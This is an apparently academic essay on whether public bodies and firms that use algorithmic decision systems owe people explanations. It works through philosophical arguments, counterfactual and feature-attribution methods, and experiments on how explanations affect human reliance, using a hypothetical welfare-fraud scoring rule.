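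The example works less well for predictions. A fine punishes a past act that somebody could have measured, but a judge deciding on bail has to predict what the defendant will do, which nobody can measure. Beckman and his co-authors object that a risk score measures how closely a defendant resembles people who reoffended and were caught, so the score reflects any bias in whom the police catch. This is a good objection to the score, but it applies just as much to an experienced judge, who has also learned mostly from the people the police caught.

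Using a model to flag people for checks seems to need less justification than using it to punish them or stop their benefits. A police officer who stops a sports car to look at its tyres has not fined anyone. Beckman and his co-authors would still object, since they regard profiling as a departure from publicity. Yet a tax office that cannot examine every return has to choose somehow, and a lottery would not give it a reason specific to the individual taxpayer either. How much less justification a flag needs depends on what follows it, which in Amsterdam could be a home visit.

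The premise about opacity is meant to show why a learned model is worse than ordinary profiling. If officers keep stopping young men, other people can notice the pattern and challenge it. A learned model can use any feature, in combinations nobody would think to look for. Beckman and his co-authors compare this with a trial in which the charge, the law, the evidence and the judge's identity are all secret. Keeping any one of these secret would be unacceptable, and keeping them all secret leaves the defendant with almost no way to contest the result.

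But some learned models are readable, and an office can publish them. If the benefits office published Rule A, which adds points for late forms and household size, claimants would know which likeness counted against them. This would answer the objection from opacity, but not the objection that likeness is no reason.

The premise about individual reasons is the most doubtful of the four. According to Beckman and his co-authors, publicity lets citizens judge whether agencies pursue the legislature's aims. Error rates and independent tests could show whether the system as a whole does this, even if no claimant learned why the office had picked her. Such evidence is much less useful to a claimant who wants to see that the office treated her as an equal.

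### A weaker conclusion about institutions

Beckman and his co-authors do not ultimately ask public bodies to give up learned models. They first ask what the model replaces. An officer who writes a speeding ticket compares the driver's face with her licence photograph, and nobody expects him to explain how he recognised her. If a roadside camera does the same job, the driver loses no explanation she would otherwise have had.

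They also ask how staff use the model in practice. Overworked officials may simply follow a score meant as advice, particularly if their employer bought the system to save money. By contrast, staff at the Swedish Public Employment Service seem to have overridden a profiling tool much more often than its designers intended.

The hardest case is a model that replaces decisions officials used to give reasons for. Here they hold that legitimacy depends on the institutions around the model, which must be public and based on reasons. The decision to introduce the model must be open and reasoned, so that citizens can judge it. The bodies that hear appeals must not use such models themselves. They call this condition both necessary and sufficient.

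That is hard to reconcile with the original argument, because if every decision needs its own accessible reasons, good institutions around the model cannot be enough. Suppose a legislature voted, after a full debate, to let a model send fines to the owners of sports cars. A motorist who appealed would come before a human tribunal, which would find no measurement of her speed and cancel the fine, but one who did not appeal would pay. Under the weaker condition, reasons therefore go mainly to people who have the time and knowledge to ask for them. In Rotterdam, few of those under investigation knew that a system had scored them.

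### Lazar's litter constables

Lazar begins with power of any kind, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Such power is in tension with individual freedom, with equality and with a community's control over its own affairs. Using it for good purposes does not remove the tension, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator. His argument can be set out in three premises:

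1. People who govern others need to use their power in the right way and to have the community's authorisation.
2. They meet these conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can establish that they do.
3. Members of the community can establish this only if those who govern can explain their decisions, or the systems that produce them.

Those who govern have a duty to explain, which Lazar calls a democratic duty because they owe it to the community that authorised them.

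Most people who believe in democracy will accept the premise about authorisation. The next premise is more surprising, because something can usually be true even if nobody can find it out. Lazar defends it by imagining a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies each one directly, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up some litter that he did not drop. If she were a constable, her order would give him some reason to obey and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But nobody can tell the constables from impostors. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give the constables authority.

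A police officer who has left her badge at home still has authority, even though she cannot prove it, and somebody at the police station could confirm who she is. Nobody in the town can confirm anything about the constables, so the comparison does not show that they have authority too. The story supports a requirement that there be some way to check.

The story also concerns only who holds power. A benefits investigator with an identity card and statutory authority is not an impostor just because her office uses a secret scoring formula. To object to the secret formula, Lazar needs his separate argument about how officials use their power. Rules restrain officials only if someone can tell when they are broken. If nobody could examine how the office chose whom to investigate, a law against choosing by nationality would restrain it very little. This argument is more persuasive than the one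 about the constables and does not depend on it.

Lazar also compares authorisation with consent. Consent counts for little if people do not know what they are agreeing to, and they must be able to withdraw it. Voters who cannot find out what an office does in their name will struggle to give informed authorisation or to withdraw it.

Lazar also makes the stronger claim that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals, because a social relationship consists partly in how people understand it. This seems to go too far. A company that secretly paid men and women the same would be treating them equally in pay, even though the women couldn't be sure of it. Lazar needs only the milder claim that having to guess is itself a disadvantage, which fits his view that legitimacy comes in degrees.

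### What an office would have to explain

On Lazar's view, the duty to explain does not require a detailed account of how a model operates technically. A competent citizen needs to know whether officials are using their power properly, and for that he thinks they should be able to explain:

- which rules the system applies, and whether anyone altered them to suit the software;
- what evidence it uses, including the data from which the model learned;
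- whether it treats like cases alike, which testers can examine by changing a feature that ought not to matter, such as race;
- how stable its decisions are, and whether developers chose arbitrarily among equally accurate models that would have treated particular people differently;
- whether it decides on relevant grounds, for example by not treating a correlation as a cause when the decision depends on fault;
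- which people made the choices that led to the result;
- who authorised those people, traced back step by step to the public;
- what value judgements went into the design.

Some of these may rule out a system altogether. Lazar thinks people's browsing history should not affect whether they can borrow money. He also objects to Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition model from data it collected illicitly. An accurate explanation of such a model would only confirm that nobody should rely on it.

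Much of the list concerns people and documents, so an office could deal with the rules, the evidence and the chain of authority without anyone understanding the model. Someone would have to run the model to test whether decisions are stable, but they wouldn't need to follow its calculations.

The demand for relevant grounds is harder to meet, because if nobody can follow a model such as Rotterdam's as a whole, nobody can easily tell whether it picks up causes of fraud or accidental patterns in the old case files. Lazar accepts that developers should, where possible, build models that show how much each feature contributed, so his exemption for technical detail is narrower than it first appears.

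Lazar gives a further reason for wanting to know the grounds for decisions. A person who makes every decision by horoscope might prosper by luck, but she would have more control over her own life if she made the same choices and understood why they were good. Lazar thinks a community that governs itself through models it cannot understand resembles the person who relies on horoscopes. The comparison is a little unfair when a model has a tested record, since horoscopes have none, but even with a good record, the community would not know why the decisions were right.

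### The teacher who cannot find out why

Lazar's argument concerns the community's control over those who govern it, while *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) starts with the individual. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could not find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh compares them with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is supposed to have committed. He could not have avoided punishment, because he did not know the rules, and he cannot defend himself, because he does not know the charge.

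Vredenburgh argues that Josef K. and the teachers lack "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities that people need to look after their interests within an institution. They need to be able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, plan around the rules, and challenge mistakes and unfairness afterwards. These abilities matter most in hierarchies that people cannot avoid, because those at the top have authority over people whose lives they know little about.

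On this account, an interest amounts to a right only if the interest is weighty, widely shared and under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and nobody could reasonably refuse to bear the burden the right imposes. Vredenburgh thinks a right to explanation meets these conditions. The explanation has to cover both how the rules lead to results and what justifies them, and experts should help provide it free of charge. The argument also applies to decisions made without algorithms, such as those of Josef K.'s court.

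The invented claimant shows both the strength of the argument and a limit to it. If she learns that late forms raise her score, she can return them on time. But she cannot reasonably change her household size, so learning that it raises her score is useful only for contesting the rule, and for that she also needs the office's reasons for it.

It is also uncertain whether explanations protect people better than the alternatives. An independent lawyer with access to the system might do more for the claimant than any explanatory letter. The proposal for free experts partly reflects this. Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that technical disclosure gives power to AI experts from private companies and creates unaccountable intermediaries. The danger is real when a supplier's engineers interpret their own product, but smaller when an expert works for the claimant, as a legal aid lawyer does.

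*No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. It covers explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions and a right based on public reason. If this is correct, it counts more directly against Vredenburgh's position than Lazar's, because officials can owe the public something that no individual can claim for herself.

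### Binns and the reasons people share

Reuben Binns applies Rawls's idea of public reason to algorithmic decisions. As Stone and Mittelstadt describe it, he argues that when decision-makers and the people they decide about disagree, reasons that both sides can accept give them common ground. Having to find such reasons also limits what decision-makers may do. For example, an office could not defend a scoring rule just by saying that the software works that way.

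Stone and Mittelstadt think this relies on public reason to settle too much. Rawls applied it mainly to the essentials of a constitution, where he expected citizens to agree on enough to reach answers. Designing a decision system involves much more detailed choices. Someone who builds a tool to predict reoffending has to decide how many people the tool may wrongly mark as dangerous for each person it correctly marks. The answer depends on disputed facts about how prison affects people's jobs, families and mental health, and reasonable people will weigh them differently.

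They allow two exceptions. Some systems may have become so important that they count as part of society's basic structure, and some apply to groups, such as members of a profession, who already share many standards. For other systems, they prefer democratic authorisation. Legislatures do not set each driver's insurance premium, but they decide who may sell insurance and forbid certain kinds of discrimination. Legislatures could set limits on decision systems in the same way and leave the technical choices to experts.

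The objection shows that public reason will often fail to produce a single answer, but it can still exclude some. Nobody can derive the correct cut-off for a benefits office from reasons everyone shares, but those reasons do forbid singling out a district for its votes. Lazar takes an intermediate position. He thinks the values built into a system should perhaps be ones nobody could reasonably reject, but that it probably matters more that they be on the public record, where people can object to them.

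### Students who lose their visas

These writers disagree about whom officials should answer to, and a recent American policy shows why the disagreement matters. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", which uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk recounts reports of 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. The government first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal records check. It did not show the students any evidence or explain how it was using the tool.

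Vredenburgh holds that the government owes the explanation to the student, who needs to know which post counted against her to contest the decision. Binns also focuses on the person affected. Beckman and his co-authors would add third parties with a stake in the decision, perhaps her university. Lazar puts the political community first but would still include the student, because the decision restricts her freedom.

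Discussing the worry that people will exploit what they learn, Lazar says that an army using AI against its enemies should explain its decisions to elected representatives in a secure setting, but need not explain them to the enemy. If the State Department privately briefed members of Congress about "Catch and Revoke", it would partly meet the duty that Lazar puts first, but the student would still not know why she had to leave. She also cannot vote, and those who can may not care how the government treats her.

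Explaining each decision only to the student affected would also be insufficient, because nobody would know how often the tool misread a joke or a quotation. Pamuk therefore asks for a "system-level justification", which uses standards that citizens have set through politics to defend how a whole system distributes benefits and burdens. She criticizes earlier arguments for a duty to explain because they neglect what a good explanation would be. This criticism is rather harsh on Lazar, whose list is quite specific, though it does not cover how many mistakes citizens should tolerate.

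People who cannot vote have the strongest need for an explanation of their own, since they cannot rely on the political community to demand one for them.

### Human minds are opaque too

Judges and caseworkers cannot always say why they reached a decision, and any reason they give may be one they thought of afterwards. John Zerilli and his co-authors have therefore asked whether critics of algorithms apply a double standard. If legitimacy requires explanations and people cannot provide them either, then human officials lack legitimacy too.

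Lazar replies that institutions do not have to read an official's mind, because they can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she had, what rationale she gave, whether she treated like cases alike and whether she had the authority to decide. Beckman and his co-authors accept that some human judgements cannot be explained, such as a police officer's recognition of a face from a crime scene. But they think learned models are worse because several kinds of opacity reinforce one another.

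Lazar's reply is convincing, but it also helps defenders of algorithms. If a record of procedure, evidence and consistency is enough for a caseworker, it should be enough for an office that uses a model. A model is even easier to test for consistency, because testers can run it twice on the same file with one fact changed, whereas a caseworker who saw the file again with a different name might remember her first decision. The caseworker has the advantage when someone asks why a fact should count, because she can answer and the questioner can argue with her.

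### A drug that works for unknown reasons

When the stakes are high, people may care more about accuracy than explanation. Lazar discusses a medical version of this objection, citing the philosopher Alex John London. A patient must choose between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better in trials, although nobody knows why. Most people would take the one that works better. By the same reasoning, a more accurate fraud model would be preferable to one that claimants could understand.

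Lazar answers that this would also justify a competent dictator. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point about private life. A skilled investor might manage a spendthrift friend's money much better than the friend does, but that gives her no right to take it over. Accuracy is a reason to want an office to use one method over another, but it does not settle whether the office may use its power that way.

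Lazar also thinks medicine is a special case. Doctors can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Pre-trial detention has none of these features. If a judge jails a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody can find out whether he would have committed a crime if released.

Welfare fraud falls between the medical and detention cases. An office could investigate a random sample of claims, including many that the model did not flag, and compare the findings with the model's predictions, so the model's accuracy is easier to check than that of a detention score. But the claimant and the office want different things from an investigation, and she has less reason to trust the office than a patient has to trust her doctor. The medical case would support an opaque fraud model only if someone claimants could trust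 had tested it.

Accuracy and explanation conflict most when nobody can state the criteria in advance. A panel hiring for an unusual research post may recognise the best candidate without being able to reduce its judgement to rules that a rejected candidate could check. If it had to use only such rules, it might choose someone worse. This is a problem for a general right to explanation, whether people or software make the choice. The problem is smaller for a benefits office, because the law already states who is entitled to what.

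### A good reason found afterwards

Perhaps an office needs to show only that its decision was right, no matter how it decided. If a claimant hid income, the office can justify demanding repayment without explaining why it looked at her file.

Lazar distinguishes a justification, which shows why an act was permissible, from an explanation, which shows how and why it came about. People can learn from a justification whether the result was acceptable, but they need an explanation to learn whether officials followed the rules or had the authority to act. They also need explanations for wrong decisions, which have no sound justification.

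Some philosophers now defend a stronger form of the objection. They imagine a second program that produces an argument for each output of an opaque model, whether or not the model relied on the reasons in that argument. The official reads the argument and accepts or rejects it. They think this would help her more than seeing the model's actual workings, which often rely on proxies for the facts that matter. A doctor who learned that a model had recommended palliative care partly because of a patient's ethnicity would not know whether the advice was good. She would know more if the second program's argument reminded her that chemotherapy would take away this patient's pleasure in food, which he dreads losing.

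This works fairly well for medical advice, because the doctor can check the reason against the patient in front of her. Discrimination is harder to detect. Suppose a benefits office's model favours Dutch claimants over foreign ones, and the second program gives four late forms as the reason for flagging a foreign claimant. That may be a good reason to investigate someone, but if the model passed over Dutch claimants with just as many late forms, no official had to justify leaving them alone.

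Defenders of the proposal argue that the reasoning of the human who decides is what matters, and they recommend regular audits to check that the stated reasons are consistent. In this example, an audit of the flagged files would find nothing wrong. The auditors would have to look at the claims the model did not flag. The official's sincerity about the files she saw would not make the selection fair.

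### Firms that govern

Arguments about legitimacy usually concern the state, and a company might reply that it does not govern anyone. Beckman and his co-authors restrict their argument to public authorities, which they think have duties that private actors lack. Lazar accepts that not all power calls for explanation. If a man loves a woman who does not love him back, she has power over him, but she does not owe anyone an explanation of her feelings.

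Lazar thinks some companies govern, because they set and enforce rules that other people have to live by. His clearest example is copyright. Governments have largely left online enforcement to the platforms, which escape liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly. The cheapest course for them is to remove too much. He argues that they are in effect rewriting copyright law, though nobody authorised them to.

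Users' agreement to the companies' terms is valid consent only if they have knowledge and a reasonable alternative, and Stone and Mittelstadt find that both are often lacking. People often do not know that a system is assessing them. A parent may find that the only school that does not use an algorithm for admissions is too far away to be practical. Poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid. Lazar adds that people who share their data also reveal things about others who never agreed to anything.

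Vredenburgh's right to explanation applies to any hierarchy that people cannot reasonably avoid, which can include an employer or a lender, so it does not depend on whether companies govern. This seems a better test than asking whether a company governs, because someone refused by every bank over the same credit score has much the same problem as someone refused by a public agency.

Stone and Mittelstadt add that the use of software requires new authority only when it changes who holds power or what kind of power it is. Insurers, for example, already have a legal power to set premiums, and they may not need new authority merely because they now use software. Johannes Himmelreich has objected that AI raises no new question of legitimacy when officials use it within systems that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new relationship needs justifying even if the coercion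 has not increased. COMPAS gave Northpointe an influence over defendants that had previously belonged to the state, and no legislature had decided how the company should use it.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, would bring private developers under public control at an earlier stage. The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Under Abiri's proposal, citizens would help draft such a document for each jurisdiction, and developers would have to use it to train their most advanced models. People could then debate the general principles behind a system, but Abiri accepts that the reasoning behind a particular decision may stay hidden. For example, someone refused a loan might know the constitution but not why the lender refused her.

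## Whether an explanation of one decision gives its reasons

A lender that refuses someone a loan can at least tell her about her own case, and the benefits office can do the same for the claimant it flagged. Suppose the office uses Rule A, which flags anyone with 70 points or more. The claimant got 72, and she asks why she was flagged.

The office could tell her what caused the output, namely that the rule turned her five late forms, 12 months at her address and household of two into 72 points. It could tell her what would have changed the output. With four late forms, she would have scored 66 and nobody would have investigated her. Or it could tell her what justifies the output, perhaps that claims from people who return forms late contain mistakes often enough to be worth checking.

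People use "reasons" for causes, for changes that would have altered the decision, and for justifications, so a letter that gives one of these can seem to give the others too. Software that explains decisions usually reports causes or changes. It cannot work out a justification from the model alone, because a justification depends on what other claims contain and on how many needless home visits are acceptable.

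### The nearest case with a different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which tell them what would have changed the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £45,000. The lender can give this explanation without revealing its model or requiring the applicant to understand it.

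To find such a statement, a computer searches for the inputs nearest to the person's own that would produce the other decision. Let x be her actual inputs, x′ the altered inputs, f(x′) the model's output for the altered inputs, and y′ the output she wanted. The search solves this problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is zero when the altered inputs produce the wanted output, y′, and grows as the output gets further from it. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered inputs and her own. λ sets the weight of the squared term, and the computer keeps raising it until the output is close enough to y′. The result is the smallest change the search can find that would have led to the other decision.

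Someone has to decide what counts as a small change, since months and late forms have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far a typical person is from the middle value, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over every input k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A five-month change then counts as small if claimants vary widely in how long they have lived at their addresses, and as large if they hardly vary. The measure also favours answers that are easier to follow because they alter only one or two inputs.

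With one fewer late form, the claimant would also have been cleared under Rule B, scoring 8 against a cut-off of 10, so she cannot tell from this counterfactual which rule the office uses. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. If the office also told her that she would have been cleared after 17 months at her address, she could rule out Rule B, which ignores the address.

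If the office gives her only one statement, the measure of distance determines which. Suppose the MAD is 1 for late forms and 12 for months, and the office leaves household size out of the search because people cannot easily change it. One fewer late form is a distance of 1, while five more months is 5/12, or about 0.42, so under Rule A the search would return the statement about her address. If the MAD for months were 4, the same five months would be a distance of 1.25, and the search would return the statement about the late form. Both statements are true, but they would lead her to complain about different things.

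Wachter and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their own tests. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against black students. When they used a cruder measure of distance, the search gave one student a hypothetical earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4.

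With the MAD measure, the answers became realistic. One black student would have had an average prediction if his exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and he had been white, which shows that his race affected the result. The answers for white students mentioned only their exam scores, even though they came from the same network. So a counterfactual that leaves out race is not evidence that race had no effect.

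### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution, another common method, gives each input a number for how far it raised or lowered a person's score from a starting point, usually the average score. For a rule that only adds up weighted inputs, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives this number as the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value.

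Suppose the office's average claimant has two late forms, 40 months at the same address and a household of three. Rule A gives this average claimant 40 + 12 − 20 + 12 = 44 points. The attributions account for the 28-point difference between that score and the claimant's 72.

| Input | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Late forms | 6 × (5 − 2) | +18 |
| Months at address | −0.5 × (12 − 40) | +14 |
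| People in household | 4 × (2 − 3) | −4 |
| Total | | +28 |

Rule A adds four points for each person in a household, yet household size counts in the claimant's favour here because her household is smaller than average. If the average household had been one person, her household size would have counted against her. An attribution therefore depends partly on the people the office compares her with. The dispute in the Loomis case over how COMPAS used gender was about much the same thing.

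Rule B's score is harder to divide among its inputs because the rule multiplies them. A claimant with the average two late forms and three-person household scores 2 × 3 = 6. Raising the late forms to five adds 9 points if the household size is still three, but only 6 if it has first been changed to two. SHAP, a widely used method based on a game-theory formula for dividing joint gains, averages over the possible orders and so gives late forms 7.5 points. LIME, another popular method, generates hypothetical people similar to the real one, records the model's outputs for them and fits a simple additive formula to the results.

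*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, includes a SHAP chart for a refused loan. The chart starts from the average score for good credit, 0.7, and shows how each fact about the applicant moved the score towards its final value of 0.32. The applicant can see which facts affected the score most, but not why a lender should care about them.

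### What a single case leaves out

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) object mainly to that omission. They argue that explaining a decision by singling out a few features presupposes that the decision-maker is entitled to use them. If the office tells the claimant that household size counted, she can accept this as a good reason only if she assumes that it is proper to count it. They also object that such explanations treat her as interested only in her own result, when she may want to know whether it is acceptable to treat anyone this way.

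Loi and his co-authors also point out that the most important moral facts about a model appear only over many decisions, such as how often it is wrong and how its errors are distributed between groups. If a lender's model uses a proxy for race, the explanation given to a refused applicant will not mention race.

Mentioning race can also mislead. Some designers include race in a model to make its errors more even between groups. If an applicant learned that she would have got the loan had she been of another race, she would suspect discrimination, but she might be wrong.

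Wachter and colleagues concede much of this. They write that large-scale statistics are generally the best way to find systematic bias, and doubt whether explaining individual decisions could help find it at all. They claim only that counterfactuals can help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time. Loi and colleagues, who want offices to publish a system's goal and how well the system meets it, accept that explanations of single cases can be useful to individuals.

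Counterfactuals can be very useful. If the claimant knows that she would have been cleared with only four late forms, she knows that one postal receipt could change the result and is worth an evening's search. Loomis could also have learned from a counterfactual whether a mistake in his arrest record would have mattered.

Returning her forms on time will also help her next year, but only if the office keeps the same rule and nothing else about her changes. Wachter and colleagues treat inputs as independent, which is reasonable for finding errors in a file but less so for giving advice, since an applicant who changes jobs to reach the £45,000 may lose points for having a new employer.

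### When the methods disagree

An attribution helps the claimant only if it is accurate about the model, and different methods often give different attributions for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such differences. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

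The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words. But on images, LIME and a version of SHAP picked out almost the same regions. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

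Later work on credit has found partial agreement between explanation methods. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model from 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but their agreement about the order was weak enough to be due to chance. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that, on a set of German credit data, only six of LIME's top ten features matched those of the SHAP methods, which all had the same top ten. The order matters because a refusal letter with room for three reasons will leave out any that are ranked lower.

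*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that they often compute different quantities. One may measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, while another measures how far the input moved the score from an average. Both numbers can be correct, and it would be strange if they matched. On this view, a method is unstable only if it gives different answers when rerun with the same settings.

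This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does not help the claimant much. If several answers are correct, the office can send her the least embarrassing one. Krishna and colleagues also note research showing that explanations can be made to mislead. *XALIGN* (2026) suggests a more honest approach: displaying the results of several methods together and marking where they conflict. In its credit example, two methods agreed on whether an applicant's age counted for or against them, but a third did not fully confirm this, so a lender would have to present the effect of age as uncertain.

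The explanation also depends on which model the developers chose. Thackshanaramana compared SHAP explanations from different models that had made the same prediction about the same case. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the two models ranked the inputs very differently. Among defendants whom both models rated as high risk, one model relied most on earlier convictions and the other on age.

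Thackshanaramana calls this an "Explanation Lottery", which makes it sound more alarming than it is. The models gave the same results for the cases compared, but not for everyone. Similarly, Rules A and B both flag the claimant, but a true explanation of one should differ from a true explanation of the other. Still, when developers choose between two models of similar accuracy, they also choose which reasons people will be given, probably without thinking about it.

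### Whether explanations help people judge

Officials also receive explanations, but they need them for a different purpose. An investigator has to judge whether the system's recommendation is right, and overrule it if it isn't. In most of the experiments described here, explanations did little to help people overrule wrong recommendations.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, which rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence increased over the three stages.

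*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a better result. Explanations increased appropriate reliance (following good advice or overruling bad advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement therefore seems to have come from people accepting good advice more often.

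The form of the explanation may matter. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations listing important features made people rely on the AI whether or not it was right. When explanations gave examples instead, people relied on the AI more when it was right and stayed about as accurate as before when it was wrong. A benefits office could show an investigator similar past claims and what officials found in them, but any bias in whom the office had investigated would then affect her judgment.

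Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested the worry about proxies. They trained a loan model to be biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which could reveal gender if it was a women's college. All participants saw the model's prediction, and some groups also saw a chart of how much each fact had counted. They judged whether each applicant would repay on time.

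The charts helped people notice the bias when gender was on the list, but not when the university was a proxy for it. In both cases the charts made people more likely to go along with the biased predictions. When the university was the proxy, more participants recognised the unfairness if they were told that the model treated men and women unequally and which universities were linked to women. They also made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group.

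The participants were crowd workers, and an experienced loan officer might spot a proxy sooner. The experiment still supports Loi and colleagues, because the information that helped was about groups rather than the individual applicant.

An official could perhaps receive information about groups alongside each case. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tried this with 48 participants who made parole decisions, some of them with explanations of how biased the AI's recommendation was. The researchers concluded that these explanations made decisions fairer. However, they produced the explanations with a random number generator, so the experiment tested how people respond to warnings about bias, not whether a parole board could produce accurate ones.

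### Reasons that language models write

Few claimants or loan officers could make much use of a table of attributions, so some developers have a language model turn the numbers into prose. Pratama and Tseng built such a system for credit decisions. They gave a small language model the four main factors in each case, along with the direction of each factor's effect, and told it to explain in two or three sentences how the factors changed the applicant's risk.

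In one case they checked, the text described three of the four factors as raising the applicant's risk when the attributions showed that they had lowered it. An applicant who believed this explanation might try to change the things that had helped her.

A single case shows that the error can happen but not how often, and the language model was tiny by current standards. Pratama and Tseng trace the error partly to unstable attributions, noting that income raised the predicted risk for about as many applicants as it lowered. That is weak evidence of instability, because a high income should lower a person's risk and a low one should raise it. Similarly, a small household counted in the claimant's favour, and a large one would have counted against her. Their practical advice is sounder. Because the language model made the mistake despite their careful instructions, they recommend checking the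 finished text against the attributions.

Readers may not catch such mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained those predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

An explanation is harder to check when a language model both makes the recommendation and explains it, because there is no separate list of attributions to compare with the text. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may well influence the answer, but it can still leave out something that influenced the answer more.

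A tester can check a stated reason by changing one fact in the file and running the model again. Suppose the model recommends investigating a claimant and cites her late forms. If changing only her nationality changes the recommendation, the stated reason was at best incomplete. But this method covers only the facts the tester thinks to change, and the tester may have to repeat each run several times if the model gives different answers for the same file.

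Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, questions whether an explanation has to match the process that produced the decision. People explain what they did without describing their neurons. For Esposito, an explanation is a reformulation that gives the listener what she needs to understand a decision, and it succeeds if she understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further. A machine could give different explanations to a claimant and an investigator, and neither explanation would have to describe the steps the machine took.

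This is plausible for justifications. If late forms are a good sign of mistakes, and the office applies that standard to everyone, it makes no difference who or what wrote the justification. But the claimant also needs to know what would have changed the result, and even an explanation she fully understands can be wrong about that. If the office tells her she was flagged because of her late forms when the actual cause was her recent move, she may return every form on time next year and be flagged again after another move.

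## Overseeing a system whose workings stay hidden

If the benefits office gives the claimant the wrong reason for flagging her, she is unlikely to find out, because she cannot see the rule. The office may have a fair reason for keeping the rule secret, but it can still publish what the system is for and how well it works, let outsiders test it, prove that it applied one rule to everyone, and answer to auditors and appeal bodies.

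### Publishing the design

Loi and colleagues call their proposal "design publicity". They treat a system as something people built for a purpose, and think the public can judge it on those terms without following its calculations. An office would publish:

- the system's goal, the limits on how it may pursue that goal, and the reasons for both;
- how the designers turned the goal into something a computer can measure;
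- how well the system does by that measure, and how they tested it;
- proof that the office uses the same system for everyone.

Loi and colleagues give the example of a stadium that scans faces at the gate to keep terrorists out. The owners want to prevent an attack without disrupting matches. The vendor has to decide how bad it is to let a terrorist in compared with turning an ordinary fan away. If it trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible, it treats the two errors as equally bad. Many people would disagree, but they can object only if the vendor tells them how it weighed the errors. Loi and colleagues want critics to be able to attack the vendor's reasons and get the design changed, though they do not expect those reasons to convince everyone.

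The benefits office faces similar choices. Suppose its goal is to find claims with an overpayment, and it screens 10,000 claims with these results:

| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,000 | 9,100 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The system finds three-quarters of the overpayments, and a third of its flags are correct. If the office had chosen 900 claims by lottery, it could have expected to find only about 36 overpayments. But for every overpayment the system finds, two people with correct claims face an investigation.

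Accuracy, the stadium vendor's measure, is a poor measure of how well the system serves this office's goal. By that measure, the system looks worse than having no system at all. It is right about 9,300 claims, or 93 per cent, whereas an office that never flagged anyone would be right about 96 per cent. A claimant who knew only that the system was 93 per cent accurate would learn very little. The office also has to say what it counts as an overpayment, since the results could look quite different if it ignored errors of a few pounds.

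The office cannot know that it missed 100 overpayments unless it also checks some of the claims it did not flag. If it investigated a random tenth of those, 910 claims, and found ten overpayments, it would estimate that it had missed 100. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 180, and the office should publish that range too.

The totals also don't show that error rates differ between groups. Among claimants with no overpayment, the system flags 240 of the 1,920 in large households (12.5 per cent) and 360 of the 7,680 others (4.7 per cent). Those in large households are more than two and a half times as likely to face a needless investigation.

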